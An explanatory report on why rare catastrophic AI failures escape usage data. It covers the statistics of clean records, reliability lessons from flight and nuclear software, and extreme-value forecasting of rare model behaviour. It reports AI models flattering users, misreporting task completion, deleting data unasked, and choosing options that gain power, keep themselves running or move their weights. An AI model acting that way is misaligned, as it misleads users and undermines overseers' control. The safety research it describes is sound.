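# Rare catastrophic AI failures that never appear in usage data

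## What usage data shows, and the argument that rare catastrophes escape it

A rare catastrophic failure of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is so infrequent per use that the record so far probably contains no examples, and so severe that a single one would be a disaster. AI companies learn much of what they know about their products' faults from the people who use them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has made this a principle called iterative deployment. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* says that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from real-world use of the current one. But companies can't learn this way about a fault that has never happened. Software engineers, nuclear engineers, airlines, insurers and economists faced versions of this problem long before AI developers did, and much of what is known about it comes from them.

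Usage data is everything a developer collects from a deployed product: ratings, telemetry, logged conversations and complaints. Each type leads to fixes in a different way.

### How developers hear of failures

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI uses these ratings to compare a new version with the old one on a small share of users before a full launch (an A/B test), and as one of the scores used to train its models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company had added the thumbs data as a training score, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main score, which had held flattery in check. Users in the A/B test liked the new version, so the test did not catch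 the problem. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. It completed the rollout on a Friday and knew by Sunday, from early usage and feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

Telemetry is the automatic record of how a product runs, including waiting times, error counts and how often people come back. It is suited to measurable faults but seldom explains them, and user complaints often explain more. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had got worse. (An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by itself, with tools such as a web browser or a command line.) Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes. The company had lowered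 the model's default amount of reasoning. A bug had made the model lose its earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour. A new instruction to write briefly had made its code worse. Anthropic undid all three changes between 7 and 20 April. The idle-session bug had passed human and automated code review, several layers of tests and the staff's own use of the product, and engineers needed more than a week to find its cause. The company says the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

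Useful reports can come from satisfied users. According to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), one of the first signs that ChatGPT was harming some of its users was a wave of puzzling emails to OpenAI's leaders from people who were thrilled with their conversations.

The conversations themselves are far too many for people to read, so AI models read them instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used an AI model to check about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. One of these, "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web search superficially, as if it were a calculator, occurred about 35 times per 100,000 in GPT-5.4 traffic. A developer that knows such a rate can train against the fault and check whether it is less common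 in the next release.

Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, the coding agent Codex and the interface that other companies' software uses to call the model, so their rates describe ordinary chat better than work in which an AI acts on somebody's systems. Privacy also limits what engineers can inspect. In *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, Willison quotes Anthropic on another set of bugs, where its controls restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not sent in as feedback.

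### Searching for failures nobody has listed

The best argument for usage data is that it can reveal faults that a grader working from a fixed list of misbehaviours would miss. OpenAI's method for finding such faults, described in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), starts from the idea that people react, knowingly or not, when a model fails them. AI judges read past conversations from users whose settings allow it and look for places where the user's mood deteriorates. For each, the judge considers whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might have caused the change, quotes its evidence and describes the effect on the user. The method then clusters the diagnoses to identify a given model's recurring faults.

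Conversations with worsening sentiment were roughly twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. That ratio is modest, but the signal can be used without knowing in advance what fault to look for. The judges also identified known differences between three successive models from the text alone, such as GPT-5's cooler tone. Newer judges were better than older ones at finding real faults without false alarms and at matching human experts' severity ratings. Users seemed unable to notice some of the faults.

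One of Sheahan's examples shows a limit of the method. A user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but didn't make clear whether to clear some cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed whole rows, without asking which was meant or making a backup. The user ran it and wrote back, annoyed, that it had deleted everything. Sheahan remarks that the fault would be difficult to detect without that reply. The evidence is a harmed user's reaction, so someone has to be harmed before the method can find the fault. That is tolerable when the harm is to a spreadsheet, but if the first instance of a failure is a disaster, the data needed to detect it won't exist until the disaster has happened.

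### Rate, severity and exposure

The definition of a rare catastrophic failure combines rate, exposure and severity. The rate, p, is the chance of the failure per task. Exposure, N, is the number of tasks (or conversations, or hours of operation) in which the failure could have occurred. If p is constant and tasks are independent, the expected number of failures in the record is pN, and the chance that the record contains none is about e^(−pN), which is above one half when pN is below about 0.7. Severity is the harm from one occurrence. No natural threshold separates catastrophic harm from lesser harm, but this report covers failures for which fixing the fault after the first event comes too late to matter much.

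Whether a failure is rare therefore depends on how many tasks a company handles. A failure that occurs once in a billion tasks is rare for a start-up that has handled a million. A company that handles ten billion tasks a year should expect ten such failures in that time and will find them in its logs.

A failure can be rare for quite different reasons. Write f(x) for the share of tasks in which the model receives input x, and q(x) for the elicitation probability, the chance that this input makes the model produce the harmful behaviour when its output is sampled. Then

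p = Σ f(x) · q(x),

summed over all inputs. Language models pick their words partly at random, so an everyday request can have a q of one in a billion: the same question goes well almost every time and very badly once. This is rarity by chance in sampling. Or q may be close to one while f is tiny, because hardly anyone sends the input that sets the failure off. Anthropic's idle-session bug was a mild, harmless relative of this type. It struck reliably, but only in sessions that had crossed the one-hour mark, a corner that the company's tests did not reach.

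The remaining possibility is that f(x) has been zero so far but will not stay there, because the situation that would trigger the failure has not yet arisen. For example, nobody may have given an agent the necessary permissions or connected it to the relevant system. More data from past usage does not help with this. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) met a small version of the problem in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, had newer OpenAI models write fresh replies, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT traffic. On average the predictions were off by a factor of about three. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most tied to agents' work, such as misreporting whether a task is complete, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. They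 suggest this is likely because the old chats contain few contexts of that kind. Even for these everyday faults, some of them fairly common, a change in how people used the models was enough to make the predictions inaccurate.

Two other kinds of harm also escape notice. One is delayed harm, such as asbestos disease, which appears decades after exposure, so the record contains the cause but not the effect. The other is common harm that no single user can see but that shows up when many conversations are analyzed together. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that those with more potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions got higher ratings than average, although severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand.

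The flattering GPT-4o update falls outside the category of rare failures that escape usage data, since the behaviour was frequent and OpenAI saw it within days. The robotaxi company Waymo is a closer case. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* recounts that Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta, an infrequent failure that could kill a child. Usage data still revealed the problem, if imperfectly, because it happened more than once. Regulators opened an investigation and Waymo issued a recall, although Austin officials reported further incidents after an earlier software update. In June 2026, according to Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the company recalled the software on all its vehicles and suspended highway driving after several cars malfunctioned.

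In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both sceptics of AI catastrophe, imagine a case inside the boundary: an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device misbehaves and causes catastrophic data loss. No company has deployed such an agent, so exposure is zero, and a single occurrence would be a catastrophe. Apart from its scale, the fault could be much like the Excel macro's.

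### The argument in steps

The worry that companies will neglect such failures can take the form of an argument:

1. Companies fix failures whose cost they bear or foresee.
2. They foresee failures mainly through usage data.
3. Rare catastrophic failures leave no trace in usage data before the first one happens.
4. No other signal or incentive fills the gap.
5. So the market provides less protection against these failures than it would if companies bore their full expected cost.

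AI companies would dispute premise 2 first. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o affair describes checks that need no users. Before a major launch, the company tests whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it hires people to attack the model (red teaming). Williams and colleagues, who write about the value of real traffic, say that traditional evaluations remain crucial for stress-testing and for capturing tail risks, the part of expected loss that comes from improbable and very severe outcomes. So companies do foresee some catastrophes without usage data, namely those that somebody has already imagined and turned into a test. It is less reassuring that when the two kinds of evidence conflicted in April 2025, OpenAI trusted happy users over its uneasy testers. It has since committed to blocking launches on qualitative warnings even when A/B tests look good. The April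 dispute was about tone, though, and OpenAI would presumably have taken a tester's report of help with a bioweapon more seriously.

Premise 3 is nearly true by definition for the failure itself. It does not cover precursors such as near misses, events that could have become disasters but did not, and these may well appear in usage data. A record with no catastrophes is also some evidence that their rate is low, though how low depends on how much usage the record covers.

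The argument depends most on premise 4, which covers everything other than usage data that might make a company act in time: customers who shun risky products, investors, courts, insurers and regulators. Pricing a risk here means making whoever can reduce it bear a cost before the harm occurs, one that rises with the risk's probability and severity. Premise 4 amounts to the claim that nobody does this for rare AI catastrophes.

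### The view that safety sells

One objection to premise 4 is that a product has to be safe before anyone will buy it. Belfield (2023) made this case in a Vox article, *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe*, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, which had undergone six months of safety work. He compared ChatGPT, which had grown past 100 million users without OpenAI having to take it down, with two products that were withdrawn. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours of racist and inflammatory remarks, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that made up academic papers, after three days. Belfield argues that safety research is in companies' commercial interest because they earn nothing from a model they have had to withdraw.

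Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, says much the same of her customers, more than 300,000 start-ups, developers and companies. She said in WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* that nobody asks for a less safe product, and she compared her company's reports on its models' weaknesses to a carmaker's crash-test videos. She argues that a buyer who knows one model invents fewer facts has no reason to choose a rival that scores worse. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* gives her some support, crediting the company's emphasis on safety with helping it to win over big business.

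In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also compare developers of self-driving cars. They observe that Waymo has a reputation for caution and leads on safety outcomes, while the more aggressive Cruise was about to shut down and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had sold off its self-driving unit. They think the link between safety and success is causal. They expect market forces to be enough in many cases and want regulation to fill the gaps.

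These cases show that AI companies have some commercial reason to care about safety, but they all involve failures that buyers or regulators could see. Tay and Galactica failed publicly within hours or days. Corporate customers can measure how often a model makes up facts because it does so often. Cruise fell behind partly because it lost its licence, so a regulator was responsible as much as the market. These cases don't help a buyer judge which of two models with spotless records is more likely to cause a disaster. Crash tests are a better analogy because they stage accidents instead of waiting for them, but they work for cars because carmakers have learned from many real crashes which accidents to stage.

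The advocates make some of the qualifications themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a company might be so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation, and their example is an agent on every device. They consider that concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident, and propose resilience and decentralisation as the remedy. They also point to social media, where it is extremely hard to attribute a harm to a product and where market forces arguably failed. Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026) is about Daniela Amodei's brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, and the difficulty of balancing safety against commercial pressure.

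Even where safety attracts buyers, it may not attract all of them. Gioino (2026) argues in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* that Anthropic's warnings reassure engineers, investors and corporate customers but alarm everybody else. She notes that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against advertisements that showed mountains, night flying or maintenance work, because each could remind people of crashes. If she is right, a company with a lower risk of catastrophe may find it unprofitable to tell the general public so.

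### A made-up developer

Consider an example with invented numbers. Suppose a developer's AI carries out 10 billion tasks a year. That is plausible, since Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025 at over 800 million, and 10 billion tasks would be about a dozen a year for each of them. Suppose also that each task has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a catastrophe, that the catastrophe would do $2 trillion of harm, and that the developer could pay at most $500 billion before it had nothing left.

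The chance of a catastrophe in any one year is then 10 billion times one in a trillion, or about 1%. The expected harm is $20 billion a year, or $2 per task, and the company could pay for only a quarter of that harm.

None of this would show up in the developer's usage data. Before looking at GPT-5.4's traffic, Williams and colleagues set about 3 in 100,000 as the lowest rate at which they could expect to detect a new misbehaviour. The hypothetical failure is 30 million times rarer. A larger sample would hardly help. Even if an AI model read all 10 billion of the developer's tasks for the year and missed nothing, there would be a 99% chance that it never saw the failure.

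## What a record without failures can prove

In the most favourable case, every task is an independent trial with the same chance of failure. This is also the simplest case for working out how much a clean record reveals about the failure rate.

### The rule of three

If each task fails with probability p, the chance that n tasks all go well is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. To find an upper bound on p, ask how high it would have to be for a clean run of n tasks to have only a 5% chance:

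e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

If n independent uses produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes about 4.6, which is ln 100.

Drug regulators rely on the rule of three. If no patient in a trial of 1,500 has a particular side effect, the 95% upper bound on its frequency is 3/1,500, or one patient in 500. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators also want companies to use the rule, instead of the rate of spontaneous reports, for certain side effects discovered only after a drug goes on sale. The stated frequency can then be far higher than the true one, which may even be zero, because 3/n is an upper bound.

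The 95% means that if the rate were above 3/n, a run this long without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the rate is below 3/n. Calculating that probability also requires an assumption about which rates were plausible to begin with.

### Three clean years

Suppose the made-up developer, with its 10 billion tasks a year and true failure rate of one in a trillion, has gone three years without a catastrophe. Then n is 30 billion, and the rule of three puts the upper bound at one in 10 billion, a hundred times the true rate. At the upper bound, the developer would average one catastrophe a year, and expected harm would be $2 trillion a year.

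Now add a rival whose product cannot cause the catastrophe at all. The rival is certain to have three clean years. The risky developer's chance of the same record is e^(−0.03), or 97%. A customer who gave even odds that a particular developer was the risky one, and then watched it for three clean years, should lower that probability from 50% to about 49%. (Investors have much the same trouble with fund managers' track records.)

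Waiting longer would help little. To bring the upper bound down to the true rate, the developer would need 3 trillion tasks without a catastrophe, which would take 300 years. It should expect three catastrophes in that time and would have only a 5% chance of having none.

### Why testing could not certify flight software

Aerospace engineers faced this problem when computers began to fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center started from the usual requirement for life-critical systems, a failure probability between one in 10 million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. To meet the strictest version, one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, the software must run for 10 billion hours on average between failures. Testing one copy until it failed once would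 take about 1.14 million years. Testing ten copies at the same time would take 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would take 114. Butler and Finelli note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies, and that a single failure is too few for a good estimate anyway.

Butler and Finelli then looked for ways round the problem. One is to extrapolate from debugging. Engineers fix each bug they find, measure the lower failure rate and project the trend forward. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to below 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend held, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the flight standard, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

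Bev Littlewood points out in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000) that debugging slows down because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. Later ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. He cites figures from large IBM systems showing that about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Engineers can also try to get around the limits of testing with redundancy. Separate teams write three versions of the program, and the versions vote, so the system fails only when at least two are wrong together. If each version has a one-in-100,000 chance of failing in any hour and they fail independently, any particular two should fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers can calculate that rate without testing for that long. But if the teams made some of the same mistakes, joint failures might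 actually happen once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely show none, and the engineers would still think the system was hundreds of times safer than it is. When researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently.

A developer might combine an AI model trained to refuse dangerous requests with a filter that checks its answers, and multiply the two failure rates to get a tiny combined rate. This calculation is valid only if the requests that fool the model are no more likely than others to fool the filter.

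### What a Bayesian may conclude

Bayesian statistics can directly estimate how likely the next stretch of use is to go well. It needs a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates before the record comes in. Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini worked out in 1993 what a clean record supports. As Littlewood summarises it, someone who has seen a system run for t hours without failure can claim only a 50:50 chance that it will survive another t hours.

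The result follows from a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely. After t clean hours, the updated probability density for a rate λ is t·e^(−λt). The chance of surviving a further s hours is the average of e^(−λs) over that density:

∫ t·e^(−λt) · e^(−λs) dλ = t/(t + s),

which is one half when s equals t. For the made-up developer, after three clean years, the formula gives a 25% chance of catastrophe in the fourth year. The true chance is 1%.

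That 25% is probably far too high, because a flat prior puts nearly all its weight on high failure rates. But a lower figure has to come from something other than the record. Bayesian updating multiplies the prior probability of each candidate failure rate p by e^(−pn), the chance of seeing no failures in n tasks at that rate. After 30 billion clean tasks, the multiplier for a rate of one in a billion is about 10^(−13), which effectively rules out that rate. For one in 10 billion it is 0.05, for one in a trillion 0.97, and for one in 100 trillion 0.9997. The record therefore barely changes the relative probability of the last two rates, although in this example they imply expected harms of $20 billion and $200 million a year.

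Engineers have therefore looked for good grounds for the prior. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) concludes, as the 1990s work did, that substantial confidence in the very high safety of self-driving cars has to come at least partly from evidence other than safe operation. Littlewood says that good development practice is surely necessary, but that there is little data connecting particular practices to the reliability they produce. He adds that a formal proof can contain a mistake, or can show that the program meets a wrong specification.

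British authorities had to assess the protection software for Sizewell B, a nuclear power station, which ran to about 100,000 lines. Showing with 99% confidence that the software would fail no more than once in 10,000 demands takes about 46,000 demands without a failure, and engineers did run a test of that size. But the test demands were not statistically representative of real ones, so the assessors had to weigh the results together with an analysis of the code and evidence about how it was written. The consensus was that the combined evidence supported a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, ten times weaker than the original requirement.

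Sizewell also had a much simpler hard-wired backup, and Littlewood shows how this can justify a stronger claim. Suppose the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a 1% chance that the backup contains any fault. Assume pessimistically that a faulty backup always fails when the main system does. If the main system's failures are independent of whether the backup is faulty, the chance that both fail on a given demand is one in a million. The backup is simple enough to inspect, so nobody has to test a million demands. The closest equivalent for an AI agent would be a fixed limit, outside the model's control, on what it can spend or delete.

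The systems may still have been safe. Littlewood distinguishes the reliability that engineers can achieve from the reliability they can demonstrate in advance, and he notes that the later service records of civil aircraft supported the claims made for them. He also mentions the Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers were equally competent but made a mistake.

### Repeated tasks and new releases

So far, this section has assumed that each task is a separate trial and that the system stays the same from one task to the next. Neither assumption holds very well for an AI product.

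Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied what happens when test results tend to repeat. In the extreme case, each result is the same as the one before, so a million tests contain no more information than one. A system that fails more than once in 10,000 demands could then have up to a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many there were. They also considered an assessor who gives a 5% probability to successive results being positively correlated. As tests without failures accumulate, the assessor's confidence that the system meets its target, calculated for the least favourable prior, rises for a while and then declines towards zero. Even a good system with a small failure rate should fail eventually, so a very long run without failures starts to suggest that the tests are too easy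 or that the checker misses failures. The effect seems to be much weaker if the assessor also gives some probability to the software having no faults.

AI workloads are often repetitive, since a company may run one scripted job thousands of times a day. Suppose the made-up developer's tasks come in batches of 1,000 near-copies that succeed or fail together. Its 30 billion failure-free tasks then count as only 30 million independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate per task rises from one in 10 billion to one in 10 million. The upper bound for a year rises from one failure to one bad batch, which would contain 1,000 failures.

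The other difficulty is that the system keeps changing. Littlewood discusses this for bug fixes, which can introduce new faults. There is no limit to how much worse a new fault could make the program, and use before the fix provides no evidence about that fault. His conservative advice is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free use since the last change.

By that standard, AI developers lose their evidence quickly. If the made-up developer replaces its model every two months, each version handles about 1.7 billion tasks. A clean record for one version bounds the failure rate at about one in 560 million, which would still allow 18 catastrophes a year. Changes other than new models matter too, as the complaints about Claude Code showed.

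Starting again from zero with each new version is arguably too strict, because successive versions usually share much of their training and many of their safeguards. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) offers a compromise. Suppose a self-driving car has a good autumn and winter record in one city, and an assessor wants to know how safe it will be there in spring and summer. The old record can support a claim about the new seasons if the assessor has reason to believe that the chance of failure in each driving scenario will be no higher than before.

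A developer could often defend the belief that a new version is no worse than the old one when it comes to everyday faults, because it can measure those in both. The belief is much harder to defend for a failure that neither version has ever shown. A more capable model may also be able to do damage that its predecessor lacked the skill to do.

### Software "proven in use"

Makers of industrial software sometimes argue that a program is "proven in use", meaning that it has run elsewhere without trouble for long enough to qualify for a safety-critical job. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) examines such arguments under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. The standard's tables follow from the rule of three. Showing with 95% confidence that a function fails at most once in 10 million hours takes 30 million hours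 of operation without a failure, and 99% confidence takes 46 million.

In Ladkin and Littlewood's main example, a client has logs showing that an operating system ran for 100 million hours without failure, more than twice what the tables require. They reject the claim. An operating system retains information from one moment to the next, so its hours are not separate trials. The natural trial is a whole run from start-up to shut-down, with every input in order, and hardly any such sequence occurs twice. The logs therefore cover a tiny part of what could happen, and Ladkin and Littlewood can't see how the client would show that future use will match them. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, notes with some exasperation that the standard recommends the method particularly for operating systems.

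A long conversation with an AI model, or a day's work by an agent, is much like one of those runs. Ladkin and Littlewood perhaps ask too much when they say that exactly the same inputs must recur, since an opinion poll can represent voters nobody interviewed. But a poll works because the pollster samples at random from the population of interest, and a developer cannot sample from next year's users.

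Even a small mismatch between past use and new use can matter, as the case of a maintenance mode shows. Some critical software has a hidden mode that lets technicians inspect its internal data. A particular combination of inputs switches it on, and while it is on, the software does not do its normal job. The supplier reasonably leaves maintenance sessions out of the usage history because they aren't normal use. A customer then installs the software in a plant where that combination sometimes occurs by accident. The new inputs differ from the old ones in only this respect, but the software fails repeatedly.

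In the formula p = Σ f(x) · q(x), the combination had f = 0 throughout the record and q = 1. If it makes up one in 10,000 inputs at the new plant, the failure rate there is at least one in 10,000, even if the upper bound from the old record was one in 10 billion.

Sometimes the missing condition is one that nobody thought of as an input. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals. The software had no use for location data, and the developer had deliberately avoided relying on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. No amount of ordinary use would have revealed this dependence, because GPS had always been available.

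Conclusions from a record without failures depend on somebody having noticed and recorded every failure that occurred. Similarly, the medical paper *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who are told that a treatment had no adverse effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Usage data isn't very thorough, because ratings come only from users who choose to give them.

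Logs that lack detail can also mislead. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied logs that record when a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. They found that assessors who tried to use such logs cautiously could still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

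### Can sheer volume make up for this?

An AI developer might reply that it is much better placed than Butler and Finelli, who despaired of running even 10,000 copies for a century. Carmakers have struggled with exposure too. *Certified Control* (2021) puts the driving needed to show, with 95% confidence, that self-driving cars kill people less often than human drivers do at 275 million miles without a death. Waymo had then driven about 20 million. A popular AI product, by contrast, could pass 10 billion tasks in a year. At that volume, and if all the conditions above hold, this is how long a clean record must last to rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence:

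| Failure rate per task | Clean tasks needed | Time at 10 billion tasks a year | Failures a year at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 3 million | under 3 hours | 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | about 16 weeks | 10 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 30 billion | 3 years | 1 |
| 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | 300 years | 0.01 |

If no failures appear, a large developer can rule out failure rates above one in a billion within four months, which no aircraft maker could do with test flights. This assurance is valuable for harms that affect one user at a time, because each user cares about the risk per use.

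More usage data helps much less with catastrophes, because more use also means more opportunities for one. Suppose a developer handles N tasks a year and has gone T years without a catastrophe. The upper bound on its catastrophe rate is 3/(NT) per task. Multiplying by N tasks a year gives 3/T per year, which doesn't depend on volume. Three years without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with a rate of one a year, whatever the developer's size.

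A record without failures gives less assurance about the coming year when usage is growing. If usage doubles every year, the coming year will contain about as many tasks as all the earlier years together. With a flat prior on the failure rate, the chance of completing those tasks without a failure is only about one half.

One precaution is to expand in stages, with each stage small compared with the clean record behind it. Researchers on self-driving cars call this confidence bootstrapping. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, its proponents consider some form of this practice inevitable, because any claim of very high safety before deployment has a real chance of being wrong. Under the flat-prior formula, a developer who wants to keep the chance of a failure in the next stage down to 1% could add only about 1% to its total exposure.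 A developer with better grounds for confidence could expand faster, but those grounds would justify the speed, not the record.

Developers can also test the model on simulated tasks, where failures do no harm. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports that Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, about 500 times what it had driven on roads. Butler and Finelli saw some promise in testing slow systems faster than they run in use. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, they could reach the flight standard in about 16 months. But Butler and Finelli warned that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. The made-up developer would need to simulate 3 trillion tasks, 300 times its annual workload. It would also need a checker that never misses a catastrophe and simulations that include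 whatever would trigger one. Methods that use the model's output probabilities rather than only counting failures may need far fewer runs.

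## Estimating the rate of failures that have not yet occurred

Butler and Finelli could only run flight software and wait for it to fail. A successful run didn't show them how close the software had come to failing. A language model, by contrast, writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and drawing one at random. Anyone who can read those probabilities can calculate how likely the model was to give a particular harmful answer, even when it gave a harmless one. The calculation multiplies the probabilities of the harmful answer's tokens, each given the tokens before it.

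An input that has never produced a failure therefore still has an elicitation probability, which a developer can measure. Two requests that a model has always refused look the same in a list of test results, although the chance of a harmful answer may be one in a thousand for the first and one in a billion for the second. A developer can also take the inputs from usage data that contains no failures and measure how likely each was to produce one.

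### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used elicitation probabilities to forecast how a model will behave on far more inputs than anyone has tested. They start with one chosen behaviour and a sample of test inputs, say 1,000. They measure each input's elicitation probability, q, and convert it into a score,

ψ = −log(−log q),

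with natural logarithms. The score rises with q, and it puts the riskiest inputs on a scale where they should lie close to a straight line.

Next they rank the inputs and keep the ten highest scores. About one input in 1,000 reaches the highest of 1,000 scores, and about one in 100 reaches the tenth highest. If S(ψ) is the share of inputs that score above ψ, the line fitted to these ten points by least squares is

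log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative because higher scores are rarer. The reason to expect a line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. It shows that the upper ends of very different distributions tend towards one of three shapes, and one of these, the Gumbel, gives a straight line here.

The last step is to extend the line. A deployment with n inputs should contain about one input whose score only one in n reaches. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives

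ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a,

and q = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns the score back into a probability.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 inputs the highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000, the tenth highest is one in 100 million, and the rest of the top ten lie on the line between them. Then a is about −3.32 and b about −14.3, and the line continues like this:

| Share of inputs at least this risky | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
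|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.53 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.83 | 1 in 10 | forecast |
| 1 in a million | −0.14 | about 1 in 3 | forecast |

A tester who drew one answer per input would almost certainly have seen no failures, and the rule of three would then put the failure rate below 3 in 1,000. If the line holds, averaging q over all inputs gives a failure rate of about 6 in a million. At that rate, a deployment of 100,000 inputs would have more than a 40% chance of at least one failure.

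Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model generated 100,000 requests for each substance. They used test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests, for two Claude models and their base models.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. Larger test sets helped, and 86% of the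 forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 came within a factor of ten.

In most of these tests, q was the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which can be computed in a single pass through the model. But a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 requests and searched them for a telltale word. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any request would produce answers containing that word more than half the time.

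Jones and colleagues also looked at behaviour that no user had asked for. A model wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for ordinary jobs in areas such as sales and medicine. Under each set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option gave it more power, kept it running or moved its weights elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an option were off by 0.05 on average. They note that these answers might not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

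Their longest extrapolations covered a thousandfold increase in inputs. They argue that extending them to billions of inputs requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. The added distance on the plot is small, but the forecast is accurate only if the line stays straight and the test contains the right inputs.

### Where the forecast goes wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, trace part of the error in such a forecast to noise and part to curvature. The noise arises because the ten highest scores vary from one test set to the next, and its distribution is the same for every model except for its scale. With ten points, it makes forecasts too high on average, because the top input in a test tends to be rarer than its rank suggests. Curvature makes the forecast too low if the true scores climb faster than the line, and too high if they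 climb more slowly.

The forecast can also fail when a deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. Suppose one input in 10,000 belongs to a type of attack that works half the time. A test of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing none of these attacks, in which case the line is fitted only to scores from ordinary inputs. A deployment of 100,000 inputs would contain about ten of the attacks. The forecast fails even though the test inputs came from the same distribution as the real ones. A better curve fit would not help either. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, nobody who sees only the common inputs can forecast the rest.

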